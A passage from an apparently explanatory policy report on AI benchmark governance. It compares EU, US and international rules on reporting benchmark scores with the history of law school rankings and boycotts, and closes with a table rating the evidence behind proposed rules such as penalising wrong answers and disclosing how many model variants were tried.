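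A buyer's private test is hard for developers to train for while few other buyers use it. If a large government published one test and tied contracts to it, developers would start optimising for that test.

In late 2026 the law still leaves developers largely free to choose how they present benchmark scores. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating this. It requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to share this with regulators on request. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets more detailed standards. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity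 means that the result isn't explained by a flaw in the set-up, and external validity means that it should hold outside the test. But the chapter concerns severe risks, so it would not cover a claim in a launch announcement that a model knows more facts than its rivals.

US federal guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. A related NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions, and applies a statistical method to 22 leading models to estimate the uncertainty in their scores. The White House's scheme for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*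 (Stanciuc, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but these assessments concern catastrophic risks. General law against deceptive advertising could apply to a false score, but is unlikely to apply to a true score that a developer chose from 27 scores.

Elsewhere, governments have mostly worked through the international network, whose ten members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the network's first guidance in July. The guidance, which is for independent testers, recommends private questions to protect against contamination and warns that automatic marking can draw testers towards whatever is easy to mark by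 machine. It does not cover how to interpret results.

None of these texts requires a developer to publish a model's rate of wrong answers, reveal how many variants it tried or say who paid for a benchmark.

### One ranking or several

Wohnig and colleagues want all benchmarks under a single system of governance. This would make results comparable and make it harder for dishonest developers to avoid detection. But the US News rankings show the danger of letting one formula dominate a field.

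A central authority would also struggle to cover all of AI. NIST concluded in an earlier draft that no single method could measure the whole field. Updates would be slow if several institutions had to agree on each change, yet AI benchmarks become outdated quickly, as SWE-Bench Pro did. Large developers could capture the authority, because they have the staff to sit on its committees and much of the expertise it would need. Rotating the membership, as Wohnig and colleagues suggest, would help only if enough qualified people worked elsewhere.

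Business schools have more autonomy than law schools, which is some evidence for the alternative of having multiple rankings. About half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, according to Contexts. A dean whose school falls in one ranking and rises in another can more easily dismiss both changes as noise. Sauder and Espeland (2006), in *Strength in Numbers?*, had already presented the advantages of multiple rankings to a law school symposium. But the comparison is loose, since business schools differ from law schools in many other ways.

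Competing rankings are not necessarily better measures either. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, criticises US News for relying on subjective surveys and its would-be replacements for making arbitrary choices. Sag still thinks abolishing rankings would be a mistake, because applicants need some way to compare more than 190 accredited schools. Buyers of AI models similarly need some way to compare them.

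Ranked institutions can also force a change by refusing to take part. In 2007, 12 colleges declined to complete the US News reputation survey and 19 liberal arts colleges pledged not to advertise their ranks, but administrators saw little chance that the magazine would stop. The law school boycott that began in November 2022 had more effect. Yale withdrew first, complaining that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and need-based aid. Harvard and other leading schools followed. In 2023 US News cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40% of the score to 25% and raised that of employment and bar exam results to 58%. It also began giving full credit for graduates on school-funded fellowships.

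US News used public data to rank the boycotting schools anyway, and Yale still came first, now tied with Stanford. The new formula made ranks more volatile, so a school could fall further without having become worse. It also gave less weight to entrance test scores, which weakened the incentive to spend scholarship money on high scorers, but schools didn't necessarily move that money back to poorer students.

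AI developers are in much the same position, because anyone can test a model that is for sale. If one leading developer boycotted a leaderboard, its models would probably still be listed, but the boycott might change the scoring. OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified was a step towards such a boycott, though OpenAI was not protesting against the lack of credit for abstaining.

The sensible compromise is to have many benchmarks with common rules for reporting. Operators could still make different choices about what to test and how to weight it, but every result would come with the error rate, the number of variants tried and the name of the funder. This would avoid most of the dangers of central control, which come from having a single test.

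### How much evidence there is for each rule

The table separates rules that have been tried on AI models from those tried only in other fields and those only proposed. No controlled study has shown that any of these rules, including those already tried, made models more honest.

| Rule | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct points for wrong answers | Tried in AI | Some developers' models guessed less afterwards and others' did not; the cause is uncertain |
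| Keep questions secret | Tried in AI | Makes memorising harder, but left FrontierMath's errors in place for 19 months |
| Rotate questions | Tried in AI | Slows leakage, at some cost to comparison over time |
| Collect fresh votes after private tests | Tried in AI | Removes the luck from choosing the best variant, but not the advantage of tuning to voters' taste |
| Publish error and abstention rates | Tried in AI by a few developers | Shows readers how much a model guesses; no evidence yet that it changes development |
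| Offer all developers equal access to a benchmark | Tried in AI by Epoch | Too recent to judge |
| Run supervised tests | Tried in AI on a very small scale | A prototype and a government programme that began with three tests |
| Encourage several competing rankings | Tried in education | Business schools kept more autonomy than law schools, but they differ in other ways |
| Boycott a ranking to change its formula | Tried in education | Worked when leading law schools did it; the ranking survived |
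| Let readers choose the weights | Tried in education | A working tool exists, with no evidence that it weakened the main ranking |
| Disclose every variant tested | Tried in medicine, proposed for AI | Arena has not adopted it |
| Cap variants or make developers rank their own | Proposed | Calculations and simulations suggest that both would reduce the advantage of many tries |
| Require developers by law to publish error rates | Proposed here as an option only | No example among the EU, US and international texts above |
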